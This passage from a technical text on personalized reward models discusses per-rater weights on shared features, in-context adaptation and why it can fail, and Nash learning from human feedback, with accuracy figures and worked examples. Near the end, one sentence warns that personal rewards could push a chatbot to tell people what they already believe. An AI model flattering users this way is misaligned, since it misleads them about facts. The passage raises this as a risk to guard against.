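If the raters differ only in their weights, a reward model can learn the weights separately for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, define the reward for person h as

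r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y).

Everyone shares the feature map φ, but each person has their own weight vector. In the triangle example, this model could represent all three raters exactly with two features.

Training updates the backbone and all the raters' weight vectors together, using the ordinary logistic loss. The only additional data it needs is an anonymous identifier for the rater who judged each pair. To adapt the model to someone new, the developer freezes the features, collects a few comparisons from that person and fits a new weight vector. This fit is a logistic regression on fixed feature differences, so the loss is convex.

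Barreto and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They simulated the raters so that they could control their tastes. Each simulated rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and always chose the response with the higher total. The reward model had to learn its own features from these choices. The table shows its accuracy for 500 new raters after it adapted to each one using ten pairs.

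| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared model, not adapted | 62.6% |
| Shared model with its last layer refitted for each rater | 62.9% |
| Nonlinear personal model on a frozen backbone, three hidden layers | 55.4% |
| Personal weights on 32 shared features | 70.5% |

Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model hardly helped, although this also gives each person a linear reward. The two methods differ in how they learn their features. When a shared model trains on pooled data, a feature that half of the raters like and half dislike does little to reduce the loss, so training does little to make it available to the last layer. In the triangle example, the best pooled reward is constant, so learning either feature would not reduce a shared model's loss. If each person has their own weights during training, features that people disagree about are useful from the start. The adapted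 principal components of Luo and colleagues address the same problem without rater identifiers.

The researchers also used the adapted rewards to choose the best of up to 40 responses to each prompt. The simulated raters preferred these choices to the shared model's more often than the reverse, and the advantage grew with the number of responses.

However, the simulation suits the method. The raters' true rewards are linear in 13 properties, their choices contain no errors, and the model has 32 features to capture those properties. Real people may care about a property only for some prompts, or change their minds.

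A second test came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models as raters, 8 for UltraFeedback and 10 for the PersonalLLM dataset. Each reward model in turn served as the new user, with 50 pairs for adaptation. Personal weights matched or beat the shared models in most cases. But each of these reward models was already an average over many people. Barreto and colleagues also removed every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. The remaining pairs are the ones where personal weights can help most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on a full dataset.

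Like any other fit to feature differences, adaptation can't determine the weights in directions that the differences don't span, so ten pairs leave at least 22 of the 32 dimensions undetermined. Better-chosen pairs would help. Barreto and colleagues cite a concurrent method by Shenfeld and others that has the same architecture and selects the pairs actively.

Barreto and colleagues also suggest interpreting each learned feature as a criterion that people use, but the training loss doesn't determine the individual features. Many feature maps give the same rewards if everyone's weights change to match, as with a single linear head. The training data can at best determine which combinations of features people disagree about.

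In their theory, if the number of raters is fixed, part of the error bound remains however many pairs each rater judges, because new users may differ from everyone in the sample. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest with one label per rater. But one label provides almost no information about a person's weight vector, so a developer who wants to train personal weights needs many raters and several pairs from each.

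Personal rewards could also encourage a chatbot to tell people what they already believe. Barreto and colleagues recommend separating differences in taste from the denial of facts when collecting the data.

### Adapting from examples in the prompt

A reward model might adapt to a person without fitting new weights, by reading their earlier choices as part of its input. Language models can often learn a task from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple transformer can fail to adapt this way even with unlimited examples.

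The transformer has a single layer of linear attention. It averages the person's feature differences (preferred response minus rejected response) and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the person's weights. However, the average is not proportional to the weights.

Suppose someone's weights are (1, 3), and half of the pairs differ by one unit of the first feature and half by one unit of the second. The person chooses the response with more of the first feature 73% of the time, and the one with more of the second feature 95% of the time. The average difference is then proportional to (0.46, 0.91). If the matrix treats both features alike, the estimated weight on the second feature is about twice that on the first instead of three times. For a new pair with the difference (5, −2), the estimated reward gap is positive, but the true gap is −1. A different matrix could correct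 the estimates for both this person and someone with the weights (3, 1). But it would estimate the weights of someone with (1, 0) as about (1.7, −0.4), wrongly implying that this person dislikes the second feature. No single matrix works for everyone, because the average difference is not a linear function of the weights.

Sun, Xu and Wei's impossibility proof for in-context adaptation from binary choices applies only to this particular architecture, although they describe the impossibility as fundamental. The choices contain enough information to determine the weights. If the feature differences span the whole space, each weight vector produces a different average, because the average is the gradient of a strictly convex function of the weights. A nonlinear calculation could recover the weights from this average, and logistic regression on the same pairs would also find them with enough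 data. Sun, Xu and Wei propose adding the time a person takes to answer, which carries information about the strength of the preference.

Barreto and colleagues found that larger models also failed in practice, apparently for a different reason. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, ten choices from a simulated rater and asked them to predict another. Both did about as well as chance. When the rater chose only by helpfulness, Gemini was right 62% of the time with the examples and 63% without them. It seems to have applied its own standard of quality and ignored the rater's choices.

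### Giving up the scalar reward

A general preference model takes both responses at once and predicts which one people will choose, without scoring them separately. It can therefore represent a cycle. Let u and v be the feature vectors of two responses in the triangle example. The formula

log-odds = 0.58 (u₁v₂ − u₂v₁)

reproduces all three pooled probabilities of 62%, and swapping the responses reverses its sign, as it should. But it depends on more than u − v. If we add the same vector to both responses, their difference stays the same while the predicted probability can change.

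Such a model doesn't supply a reward to maximise, so reinforcement learning needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. In the triangle example, the solution gives each of the three responses a third of the time. This treats the raters equally, but each gets an average reward of 0. If a chatbot had personal weights and could identify the user, it could give each rater a response with a reward of 2.6.
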